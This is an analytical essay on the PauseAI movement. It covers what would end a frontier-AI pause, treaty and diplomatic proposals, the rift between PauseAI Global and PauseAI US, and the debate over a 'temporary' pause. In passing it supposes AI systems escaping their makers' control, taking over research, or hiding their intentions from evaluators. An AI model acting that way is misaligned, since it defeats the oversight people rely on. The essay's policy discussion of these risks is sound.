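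How democratic such a veto would be depends on what counts as "sufficiently large". If each UN member had one vote and one third of them could block a deployment, the 65 least populous members, with roughly 1% of the world's people, could do it. If votes were weighted by population, with the same threshold, India and China together could block any deployment. The rule also covers only deployment, so a vetoed system would already exist in somebody's data center, and its owner would be strongly tempted to use it.

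Other treaty drafts are more explicit about who decides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would create an executive council that governs by unanimous consensus and at first consists of the United States and China. A technical body under the council would track chips, evaluate models and update the limits on training. Its director could change key limits in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval. Either government could therefore keep a limit in place against the other's wishes, and no third country would have a vote at the start.

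The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the main decision to experts. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a pause would begin when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests separate bodies, with a council for the key political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, and an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance. That division would suit PauseAI's condition best, because the commission could report on whether the evidence for safety was good enough and the council could still refuse to end the pause. The convention might also confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory, which would settle who owned a dangerous system before one existed.

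### Elmore's "Pause World"

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is less particular about the institutions. In her essay "Pause World", she writes that governments could implement the treaty and the pause in many ways, and she focuses more on what people would do with the time. The main question would change from how much AI they can build to how much they should.

She argues that if a body like the United Nations oversaw the treaty, the democratic powers would provide democratic oversight and deal with the less democratic ones through diplomacy. She thinks even a treaty between just the United States and China would represent the Earth's people better than the current race does. It would also remove the competitive pressure to build recklessly, and more countries could join later.

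The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, but Elmore is comparing the treaty with a race in which a few unelected companies make the decisions. Her argument about competition is stronger because it holds even if neither government represents its people well. She may be too optimistic about representation. Two governments that had agreed to stop racing could also agree to keep the technology for themselves, leaving the other four fifths of humanity no better off. She claims only that such a treaty would be an improvement, which is a good reason to start a pause, but ending one requires *strong* democratic control.

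Some of the questions Elmore leaves open bear on whether voters and officials could be in control at all. She asks whether world leaders can consult AIs without compromising their judgment or loyalties. If a government relied on an AI's advice about whether to approve that AI's successor, the decision might be democratic only in form. She also asks how to keep special interests, or the AIs themselves, from taking over research, and whether a central body should conduct it.

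Elmore also argues that halting training would let outside researchers catch up, so legislators would no longer have to rely on AI companies for information. The experts who understand frontier systems best now mostly work for the AI industry or depend on it, she writes, and peer-reviewed studies generally cover models that are at least a year old. She suggests the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for persuading countries without AI industries to stay out of the race. That treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy.

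### Which systems would pass

The pause would end for a system if it had a sound guarantee of safety and an accountable international body decided on its use. A system with neither would stay prohibited, and this includes any frontier model that a company trains today on its own authority.

A safe system controlled by one firm would not meet the requirement for democratic control. But control can be separated from ownership. In many countries, a private company owns the power lines while a public regulator sets the prices and decides who must get a connection. Similarly, a firm might own the data center and earn a fee, provided that other people set the system's instructions and could shut it down, and that the firm could not secretly change those instructions. PauseAI's veto over instructions and values seems to allow for this arrangement.

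The pause would continue even if every parliament in the world approved a system whose developer could not show that it was safe. The developer would still lack the required guarantee, and a vote does not change what the system will do.

The two requirements are partly linked, because a safety proof depends on someone specifying which effects are acceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an earlier essay from the Existential Risk Observatory, calls the choice of values for a superintelligence "incredibly fraught". If a company made this choice alone, it could prove its system safe by a definition that most people reject. Some of the democratic work would therefore have to come before the safety proof.

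An elected government that ran a safe superintelligence alone would be a harder case, since its citizens could hold it to account. PauseAI's wording still excludes it, because it would be a single country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American president who used the system entirely as American voters wished would still exercise power over billions of people who had no vote. Even the voters might soon lose control, because the party in office could use the system to learn how to persuade each of them and would have little reason to share it with the opposition.

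A treaty body that excluded undemocratic states would leave out China, whose involvement PauseAI considers crucial. If it included them, some votes would belong to governments whose citizens cannot replace them, so "democratic" would have to mean that power is spread among many states. Giving these governments a right to block is less dangerous than giving them a right to command, since they could not use it to direct the system against anyone. But a coalition of them might withhold consent until the developer agreed that the system would never help their critics.

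The last difficult case is a majority that knowingly accepts a risk. Suppose that 60% of the world's people, in a fair vote, chose to deploy a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone, because they expected it to cure most diseases. The vote is irrelevant if safety means proof, but if it means keeping risk below a tolerable level, somebody has to set that level, and voters have a better claim to do so than engineers. It would matter greatly whether they set the limit in advance, for all systems, or waived it once a particular system was ready and its benefits were in sight. The 40% who voted no would face the same 2% risk, and they could not undo the result at the next election. A blocking coalition would protect them better than majority rule, but no clause can protect them completely, because states that can write a treaty can also amend it.

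### Whether this is the harder requirement

Democratic control may be harder to achieve than safety. Almost nobody gains from a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, so even rivals have some reason to share safety research. Sharing control, however, would require the strongest governments and companies to give up power they expect to have. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* notes that many people already find PauseAI's global treaty politically unpalatable. That treaty would only stop training, and running a superintelligence jointly would take more trust than agreeing not to build one.

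Success in making AI safe could also weaken the case for cooperation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, compare the present race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so one leaves only out of fear that the others will. Landemore and Tang think countries are in this position because a shared slowdown is worth more to each than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the country in the lead.

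Whether a country does better to hold back or break away depends on the danger. Suppose it values shared control at 1, sole possession of a superintelligence at 3, and a catastrophe at −10. If the probability of catastrophe is p, breaking away is worth 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p. That is less than 1 when p is above about 15%, so a country that trusts the others does best to hold back. Below 15%, it does better to break away even if everyone else holds back. The numbers are invented, but any numbers that put sole possession above shared control give the same pattern. A proof of safety would bring p close to zero and remove the fear that had kept countries from breaking away.

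The best answer is to set up the institutions early, while governments are still afraid. If a treaty had already put the chips under inspection, a country that tried to break away would probably be caught before it finished training, and it could no longer count on being the only one with the resulting AI. Most of the political work would then come at the start of the pause, and anyone who thinks a global pause is possible has already assumed that governments can do it. Landemore and Tang add that no single world power has to control frontier AI. Countries need assurance that their rivals are holding back, which requires verification and an observer that all sides trust. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds could not reassure a rival government.

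One proposal is a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies. Such assemblies usually consist of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. A global assembly with 1,000 seats allocated by population would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. This would represent people more directly than votes by governments, although members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to disagree with their governments. The assembly could make it much harder for a government to say that its people want to race to develop AI, but it could not force that government to stop.

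PauseAI's answer to the lack of political will is to create public demand. In its funding appeal, it recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the campaigners but told them she could not act without public support. This is a believable account of how a treaty might begin in a democracy, but it applies less well to governments that do not depend on votes.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

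Governments discussed AI at an unusually high level in the autumn of 2026, but they did not create a body that could decide when to end a pause. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply a focus on PauseAI's concerns. Neither the dialogue nor the channel can approve or forbid a training run. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought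 the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could also be useful under a treaty, because inspectors will sometimes find suspicious things that have an innocent explanation.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is human control, which is a much weaker standard than democratic control because a dictator who personally approved every decision of a superintelligence would meet it.

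The United Nations came closer to what PauseAI wants. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He shares PauseAI's concern about who holds power, and in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) he describes it moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He says the UN has the legitimacy to lead, although postwar institutions are not equipped for this shift. But he did not ask for a pause, and he said the purpose was not to stop innovation.

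Two existing UN bodies could contribute to a decision about ending a pause. Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice and that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At the Dialogue's first meeting, in July, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The panel could advise on whether the evidence for safety was good enough, and the Dialogue could become the forum where governments decide whether to proceed. At present, the panel has no inspectors and the Dialogue cannot take binding votes.

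Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a form of control her country could use sooner. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said it had to be a condition of the sale. The switch would let Barbados control the AI it buys, but it would not stop the same model from running elsewhere.

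## How PauseAI Global and PauseAI US present the goal

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US would end a pause on almost the same condition. They disagree much more about how campaigners should treat people who work for AI companies. By September 1, 2026, that dispute had led PauseAI Global to publicly withdraw its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. Their descriptions of the goal also differ in places, and a few of the differences would matter in a treaty.

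### The two organizations' own words

PauseAI Global presents the goal in a detailed proposal and repeats it more briefly elsewhere. Its list of values has both halves of the condition in one sentence, and da Rui and Fournes restated the goal in their mid-2026 funding appeal. PauseAI US's wording comes mostly from short texts for donors and volunteers, such as *Donate to help Pause AI*, and from what Elmore told the Future of Life Institute.

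| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | "frontier AI development"; in the appeal, building "superintelligent systems" | "frontier AI development"; elsewhere "powerful AI systems" or AGI |
| For how long | "until or unless we know how to keep them safe and under control" | "until we know how to keep them safe"; "while it is dangerous" |
| Who must be in charge afterwards | "democratic control" | "representative oversight" |
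| What the demand is for | "an instrument, not our end goal" | A treaty, but also a change in which policies people find acceptable |

In "until or unless", "until" suggests that people will one day learn to build a safe superintelligence, and "unless" allows that they never will. "Under control" is vaguer than PauseAI Global's usual "democratic control". It could mean only that the system obeys its operators, in which case a superintelligence that obeyed a single company would meet the condition. Da Rui and Fournes probably did not mean to lower the standard, since they complain in the same appeal that companies are racing "without democratic buy-in".

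PauseAI US leaves democracy out of its shortest statements. On the volunteering site Points of Light, it sums up its proposal as "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe", which a company could read as a purely technical test. Elmore's version for the Future of Life Institute includes representative oversight, but oversight is usually weaker than control. A parliament that could question a company about its superintelligence, but not stop the company from using it, would still have oversight. Elmore seems to want more than oversight, because in her essay "Pause World" governments run the treaty themselves.

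The phrase "simply not building AGI while it is dangerous", from PauseAI US's donation page, requires more than knowing how to build AGI safely. If scientists published a reliable method for building safe AGI, but following it doubled the cost of training, AGI would still be dangerous because some developers would skip the method to save money. Read literally, the phrase would keep the pause going until someone stopped those developers from doing so. PauseAI Global would reach the same result by having an agency approve each large training run.

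Neither organization probably chose its words with such cases in mind. PauseAI US also said on its donation page that its protests follow the PauseAI proposal, which would mean that both organizations have the same written condition.

According to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, PauseAI US campaigns for a treaty against smarter-than-human AI and also for state and federal safeguards on frontier development. PauseAI Global has become more insistent on the treaty. In October 2024, PauseAI wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", singling out the United States. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes described the demand as "never a unilateral pause", because they worried that people would otherwise think the plan was for the West to stop while China won.

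### Why PauseAI Global makes one demand

Da Rui and Fournes distinguish their goal, which is to prevent a catastrophe, from their demand for a pause. They demand a pause because they think it is the most direct way to gain time, and because it is concrete enough for a movement to organize around. They write that they would back a better approach if one appeared.

They list five things that a pause would need:

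- a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding;
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
- enough political will in several major powers;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI Global thinks it can help with the mandate, the political will and the response to events, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organizations. All three tasks depend on many people asking for the same thing. The demand has to be simple enough for a volunteer to explain to a neighbor, and clear enough for a politician to know what would satisfy the people writing to her, though a set of carefully hedged policies might be better advice.

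Fournes also argues that a precise demand makes the movement harder to capture. Suppose the largest developers agreed to a licensing system that they could easily afford and their smaller rivals could not. If campaigners had asked for "responsible AI", the developers could announce that the campaign had won, and many supporters would believe them. The announcement would be less convincing if the demand had been a pause, because anyone could see that training was still going on. One precedent raised in the discussion under the appeal was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency that critics say fell under the influence of the railroads it regulated.

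PauseAI Global's willingness to switch to a better lever weakens this protection. The same developers could present their licensing system as the better lever, and the executive team, which PauseAI describes as the decision-making body of PauseAI Global, would have to decide whether it was. A team that understood the subject might recognize a bad offer more easily than the public would, but supporters would then be relying on the team's judgment instead of a demand they could check for themselves.

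Fournes says a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk would help with many good policies besides a pause, such as red lines, an international AI agency, verification, and the capacity to pause. Governments could adopt most of these without stopping any training. A country that prepared for a pause but never started one would not need a condition for ending it.

In practice, PauseAI Global has kept asking for the pause. When public interest in AI safety surged in the late summer of 2026, Fournes told supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians. He wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi, and he wanted the British government to convene a summit on such a treaty.

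A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, agreed with most of the appeal but thought there were "much more palatable ways to present this to policymakers" than the word "pause". The member preferred a pause of at least a couple of years or, failing that, the capacity to pause. Fournes replied that adapting the message for politicians is mainly the job of policy organizations, and that PauseAI Global is happy to defer to those that see the world in roughly the same way. This division of labor is sensible, but negotiators would be tempted to trade away the terms for ending a pause, and people who campaigned for a conditional pause could get one that expires after two years.

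A simple demand also attracts people with different reasons for making it. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. PauseAI Global sometimes appeals to these other concerns when recruiting. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with worries about employment and leads on to catastrophic risk. People who want AI stopped because it threatens their jobs can march beside people who fear extinction, but proof that the next model was safe would give only those who fear extinction a reason to let training resume.

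Da Rui and Fournes are more optimistic. They report that after the London march in February 2026, people who had come because of present-day harms settled on the pause "of their own accord". A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that each table at the closing assembly only listed its worries, and that the organizing groups had agreed before the march to make the pause its demand. The participant's account is more specific, and if it is accurate, the assembly is poor evidence that people with other concerns come to support a pause by themselves.

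### How the charter binds the chapters

PauseAI Global tries to hold its chapters to a common position through a federation charter. Each chapter adopts the core values, a mission statement, the public positions, guidance on messaging and a code of conduct, which it can build on but not contradict. The French chapter, for example, ran its own campaign to collect AI safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections. But it would presumably breach the charter if it announced that it wanted a permanent ban, or that a safe AI would not need democratic control.

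Chapters use the PauseAI name under a brand license, which the global team can revoke. As of mid-2026, the team was still arranging to control the domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those too. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important national requests go to the global communications director. Every member signs the code of conduct.

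Da Rui and Fournes say they want these powers so that the movement can grow quickly without its values changing, and that they do not intend to micromanage. They compare the federation to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms. Their examples support this, since chapters planned and ran most of the events that the appeal presents as achievements.

The chapters seem to agree on the goal itself. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's main aim is the same agency-run global pause that PauseAI Global proposes. The charter applies to official positions, so volunteers can still disagree about whether or when a pause should end.

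PauseAI US never fitted well into this arrangement. In February 2026, PauseAI still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. A few months later, da Rui and Fournes began their appeal by noting that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". PauseAI US still had the name when PauseAI Global disendorsed its leadership, so PauseAI Global apparently could not easily take it back.

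The shared name causes problems. When Elmore appeared on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, the host introduced her as the executive director of "PauseAI", and few listeners would have known there were two organizations. A commenter under the appeal argued that anything either organization does, good or bad, affects the reputation of both, and that only a new name, not a disclaimer, would change this.

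### Elmore's case for confrontation

PauseAI US also wants one simple demand, partly for its side effects. In its listing on the donation site Every.org, PauseAI US writes that it can do good even if it never wins a treaty. It expects most of its influence to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. A politician who would once have found mandatory testing extreme may find it moderate after hearing from constituents who want all frontier training to stop. The organization also considers a pause much easier to explain than alignment, which gives people outside the field nothing to do.

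Both organizations value the demand partly as a means to something else, though PauseAI Global says so more explicitly. Their purposes could still lead them in different directions. PauseAI Global wants to build a large constituency, so it needs a demand that a great many people are comfortable supporting. PauseAI US needs to keep asking for more than politicians currently accept in order to move the Overton window, and it would lose much of that effect if it switched to a milder policy.

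Elmore's more controversial argument, made in a post on X in June 2026, is that it is wrong to work for AI companies and wrong to defend them. She has said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US. She believes superintelligence could soon kill everyone, so in her view people who knowingly help to build it are doing something terrible, and friends or colleagues who stay polite about it are making it easier for them. In one of her short essays on calling people out, she argued that hesitating to correct them would "sell out the entire world for their comfort".

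She applies this to people who consider themselves allies. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of the interview show *Doom Debates*, she and Shapira discussed whether campaigners should publicly shame those who join the companies. The people she criticized included Shapira himself, several well-known writers on AI risk, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. Shapira objected to her habit of psychoanalyzing people, but credited her with widening the debate and raising uncomfortable truths.

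According to one critic's summary, Elmore does this in public because she thinks that the situation is an emergency and that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore. She also thinks that an angry confrontation might be the first step toward changing somebody's mind, and that it brings in donations and volunteers. These are mostly claims about what works, and there is little evidence either way. Scholars of social movements describe a "radical flank effect", in which a movement's most confrontational members make its moderates look reasonable. But the confrontational members can also make the whole movement look bad, which is more likely when both wings have the same name.

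The moral argument is weakest on what people at the companies believe. An engineer who expects a disaster and stays for the salary is in a different position from a researcher who sincerely thinks that safety work inside a company lowers the risk. The researcher may be mistaken, but that would not prove bad character. Elmore answers that everyone she has called out has already made "a conscious deal with the devil". To support that, she would need to know their motives, which are much harder to show than their actions.

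Elmore's view of safety research comes closest to a real difference with PauseAI Global over the condition for ending a pause. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause in capabilities, with real regulatory power from outside the industry. If she is right, today's research at AI companies does almost nothing to meet the safety half of the condition, and meaningful work on it can begin only once training has stopped. PauseAI Global's condition does not depend on when or where the research takes place, so a developer that produced a sound guarantee tomorrow would meet the safety half.

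Many of the people best able to do that research during a pause would be those Elmore condemns, since by her own account most of the leading experts depend on the industry. They could presumably do it for a regulator instead. But in another essay, she imagined the world turning against AI developers after a disaster, and compared their legal defense with the one Nazi leaders offered at the Nuremberg trials. One critic thought this would end useful cooperation, such as company researchers publishing findings that campaigners could show to politicians. Others replied that wanting a court to judge people who endanger everyone is lawful and different from calling for violence. Both points are reasonable. Researchers who expect to be put on trial have less reason to share what they know, even if the trial would be fair.

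### The disendorsement

Tone became a more urgent question in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that groups opposing AI development were facing questions about the attack, for which police had arrested a 20-year-old. PauseAI called such violence morally wrong and contrary to its objectives in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. It said it wanted its members to be respectful and act in good faith because it believed this would lay the foundations for a pause.

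Da Rui and Fournes treated association with violence as one of the main ways their movement could fail, and they promised to dissociate PauseAI publicly from anyone who advocated violence. When PauseAI Global disendorsed "current PauseAI US leadership" later that summer, it relied on a broader idea of nonviolence. It said it endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence both in principle and in their results.

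It also argued on strategic grounds that campaigners would not succeed by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table", and that shaming people would not build a broad or lasting movement. It believed that the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and it wanted to make it easy for people to do so. The disendorsement applied to PauseAI US's leaders, not to American volunteers, and PauseAI Global said it looked forward to working with those volunteers.

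These grounds are about conduct. PauseAI Global did not accuse Elmore of wanting too long or too short a pause, or of neglecting democratic control.

PauseAI US's staff had defended the conduct earlier in the summer, in comments under the appeal. Alvaro Cuba, the development director, said that Elmore was confronting people with the organization's belief that advancing AI capabilities is "personally and morally wrong". Cuba thought that without voices like hers, people who announce on social media that they are joining an AI company would hear mostly praise. The staff extended the criticism to sales and design teams, arguing that these employees could find work elsewhere. They also said the organization's top priority was sending volunteers across the country to meet the local staff of members of Congress, not Elmore's posts.

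Several readers who disliked Elmore's style still thought PauseAI Global had given a bad reason for breaking with her. They found it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people have to judge character to decide whom to trust. The democratic half of PauseAI's own condition also requires judging character. Before an agency let a company operate a superintelligence, it would need to know whether the company's managers keep their promises and tell inspectors the truth.

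PauseAI Global could answer that broken promises are actions, which anyone may criticize. It has criticized them itself, for instance when it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 over safety commitments that it said the company had broken. The distinction between actions and character is clear enough for a company, but less clear for a chief executive who has broken several promises, because listing them is bound to leave an impression of the person's character.

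PauseAI Global has not always preferred gentle methods either, and it objects less to pressure on companies than to contempt for the people who work at them. In a September 2025 post, it said it was not behind the hunger strikes then under way against AI companies but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to make such sacrifices. It hoped the strikes would force the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic to explain why they were still racing.

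PauseAI Global and PauseAI US therefore set much the same condition for resuming training. Their safety requirements are the same in substance, and "democratic control" and "representative oversight" probably differ only in emphasis. Their disagreement over allies could still affect whether that condition is ever met, because a treaty would need support from experts and officials who have friends at AI companies or have worked there.

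### Where the organizations stand now

PauseAI Global's money was due to run out in October 2026. Fournes then reported a significant donation that would extend it by about two months, to roughly December. If no more arrived, he said, the organization would go back to being run by volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes said that keeping the executive team and two training conferences a year would cost at least $300,000 annually, about half of what PauseAI Global had spent in its first three years.

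Some chapters would be affected more than others. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members and its own salaried staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. Its funding from PauseAI Global lasted only until the end of June 2026, and no funding had been confirmed beyond that date.

PauseAI US had three employees in the summer of 2026, including Elmore, and was also looking for donors. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote in late November that grassroots groups have had very little funding compared with the rest of AI safety, and that new money would be useful within weeks.

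The shortage also affects how precisely PauseAI can state its demands. With about $1 million a year, PauseAI Global would hire a policy director, partly to make them "rigorous". Until then, it has nobody in that post to decide what would count as a guarantee of safety or how many countries would be needed to block a superintelligence.

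## Whether the pause is meant to be temporary

In September 2025, PauseAI Global removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, which more than 700 people had already signed. PauseAI explained in a newsletter that some people "reasonably felt" the word implied that somebody would soon work out how to build powerful AI systems safely. In the new version, PauseAI asks governments for a treaty that would halt training of the strongest general-purpose systems until people have learned to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control.

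PauseAI called this a minor change for clarity. It said its position had always been that nobody should keep racing while alignment remained unsolved, whatever individuals thought about how hard the problem was. This suggests that people in PauseAI disagree about how long a pause would last, and the new wording lets all of them sign the same text.

A pause that ends when PauseAI's conditions are met is temporary, whether it lasts five years or ninety. Deleting the word "temporary" would matter to the policy only if nobody ever met the conditions, and PauseAI's proposal already allowed for that. PauseAI was therefore right that its policy had not changed, but the new wording gives signers a different impression. A politician might have signed because "temporary" suggested a break of two or three years, which she could defend to voters. PauseAI invited signers to email if they wanted their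 names removed and kept everyone else's, so anyone who missed the newsletter is now listed as supporting a text they may never have read. Most signers probably wouldn't object to the deletion, but those who would are the people the word had reassured.

PauseAI was slow to remove the word "temporary" elsewhere. It had added the word to the headline of its October 2024 proposal in February 2025, and a copy of the proposal on another website still had it in March 2026, six months after the change to the statement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, also said PauseAI wanted a "temporary pause".

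This looks like an oversight, but one PauseAI has reason to avoid. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, it expects governments to adopt a compromise instead of its exact proposal, and warns that a bad compromise could be worse than no pause. Its remedy is to be "consistent and clear" about what it wants. A negotiator who preferred a two-year pause could have quoted PauseAI's own proposal in support.

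### Indeterminate length and the fear of a taboo

On the same page, PauseAI describes the pause as "of indeterminate length" and contrasts it with the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. An indeterminate pause could still be short. If researchers found a convincing method next spring and governments agreed on how to control the result, the pause could end next summer.

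PauseAI refuses to set an end date for a practical reason. Critics worry that a pause would let less careful companies catch up with today's leaders. PauseAI says this would be a fair concern about a time-based pause, because a larger and more reckless group of companies would all start training again when the time ran out. Under PauseAI's condition, each company would first have to show that its system was safe.

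The pause has no set end date, which raises a worry that PauseAI attributes to Nick Bostrom. If fear of AI kept growing during a pause, people might come to regard all AI development as taboo, or governments might outlaw it. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI and might face other existential risks that AI could have helped it avoid. By PauseAI's account, Bostrom did not think fear of AI had gone too far yet. PauseAI answers that it would state clearly when development should resume, and that it wants to ban only the largest general models.

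The narrowness of the ban is the stronger of this answer's two parts. People who used AI every day at work, or whose doctors used it to read their scans, would be unlikely to start treating all AI as forbidden. They might still come to see training a superintelligence as forbidden, however strong the evidence of safety, and only the clear condition for ending the pause could prevent that.

A condition can make a pause temporary only if outsiders can tell when it has been met. In March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting a date for its return. The American regulator let it fly again after 20 months because investigators had found the software that was pushing the planes' noses down, and the regulator could list the repairs and training it required. Many passengers were still nervous, but airlines and officials could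 point to the list.

PauseAI has no such list. A developer with broad expert support but no mathematical proof would satisfy one of PauseAI's descriptions of safety and fail another, and opponents could always quote the stricter one. Officials would also have an incentive to delay. Everyone would know whom to blame if an official approved a training run that ended in disaster, but nobody could name the patients a safe AI would have cured if she refused. A vague condition would let her refuse every time and truthfully say that nobody had met it yet.

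So PauseAI's answer to the taboo worry does not work with the current condition. It could work if PauseAI replaced "safe" with a stated level of risk and an agreed way of estimating it, before a pause began and before there was a finished system to argue about.

A taboo would also make the condition harder to meet. Few students would choose to study a technology that society had rejected, and governments would have little reason to fund research on it. PauseAI's plan to approve some training runs would help by keeping a small group of people working on large models and producing evidence.

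PauseAI Global's strategy may add to the problem. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes asked supporters in 2026 to press for a pause treaty, but he did not say how long the pause would last or what would end it. That is understandable in an emergency appeal meant for the next few days. However, in a comment on PauseAI Global's funding appeal, Fournes wrote that the ultimate aim is a change "deeper and harder to reverse" than a government decision, a shift in norms about what is acceptable. He argued that if one president adopts a policy without public backing, another can drop it just as quickly.

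He is right that a pause would have to survive elections, and a strong norm would help it do so. But the same norm would make it harder for a government to end the pause for good reasons. One participant in the online debate about the split between the two PauseAI organizations thought that AI research becoming taboo was almost necessary for any lasting shutdown.

A norm can be strong and still have a condition attached. Almost everyone accepts that companies may not sell a new drug before testing it in trials, and hardly anyone concludes that medicine is wrong. The public learned the rule and how to satisfy it at the same time. If PauseAI's supporters learn only that training must stop, they will probably hear about the condition for resuming it much later, from a company that wants to resume.

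Critics outside the movement expect a conditional pause to become permanent by default. They doubt that anyone could prove an AI system was not hiding its intentions, and they think governments would keep extending a pause because the jump in capabilities at its end would look more dangerous every year. One of their examples is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a complete phase-out. But Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already legislated to abandon it, so the moratorium was not the only cause. By contrast, biologists who voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed them, after agreeing on how securely to contain each type. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where nobody has agreed on what would count as safe, as is the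 case with AI today.

### What leaders and members want

PauseAI's leaders accept a pause with no end date, but some of their public statements also leave out the condition for ending it. In a 2024 documentary that Goldman mentions, Elmore holds up a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." She presumably expects a fairly long pause, since she thinks meaningful safety work will begin only after capabilities research has stopped.

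Taken literally, the sign is an argument for a permanent ban. A sign has room for only one sentence, and Elmore's longer statements include a condition, but far more people will see a photograph of a protest than will read a treaty proposal. One PauseAI supporter objected to an earlier version of Transformer's guide, saying the group was "anti-AGI" and not anti-AI. Transformer then clarified that the groups it covered do not all oppose every form of AI. "Anti-AGI" describes PauseAI's target better, but it suggests opposition to any AGI, and PauseAI would accept one that was safe and under democratic control.

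A founding director of PauseAI Australia wrote under the funding appeal that his initial gut feeling was about a 15% chance of a pause treaty ever happening. He said recent events had raised his estimate, but it was still well below 50%. People who think a pause will probably never happen have little reason to argue about how it should end.

The ending members would accept also depends on why they joined. PauseAI writes in its FAQ that most people in the movement "consider themselves techno-optimists", that many work in AI development or love gadgets, and that they found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk, but it cites no survey. The Australian director's estimate that about half of new members care much less about extinction is one person's impression and covers only one country.

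Both could be true, since someone can love new technology and still join because an AI took her job. The movement has also changed since PauseAI wrote much of the FAQ, when the group was new and GPT-4 was the model people asked about. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes reported about 200 volunteer applications a month, or 2,400 a year, which is about four times the membership of just over 600 that PauseAI had reported in September 2025. Many applicants never become active, but if a quarter of them did, newcomers would roughly equal the old membership within a year.

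A proof of safety would answer a techno-optimist's fear of extinction, but it would do much less for members with other objections:

- **Jobs.** A safe AGI would do what its operators wanted, and many employers would want it to replace their staff. A reliable system would be better at this than an unreliable one, so a proof of safety could make the threat to jobs worse.
- **Copyright.** A proof would show how a system will behave, but an author's complaint is that the developer used her books without permission. That remains true however well the system behaves.
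- **Data centers.** Neighbors object to the noise, the demand for water and electricity, and the loss of land. If training resumed after a proof, companies would build more of them.

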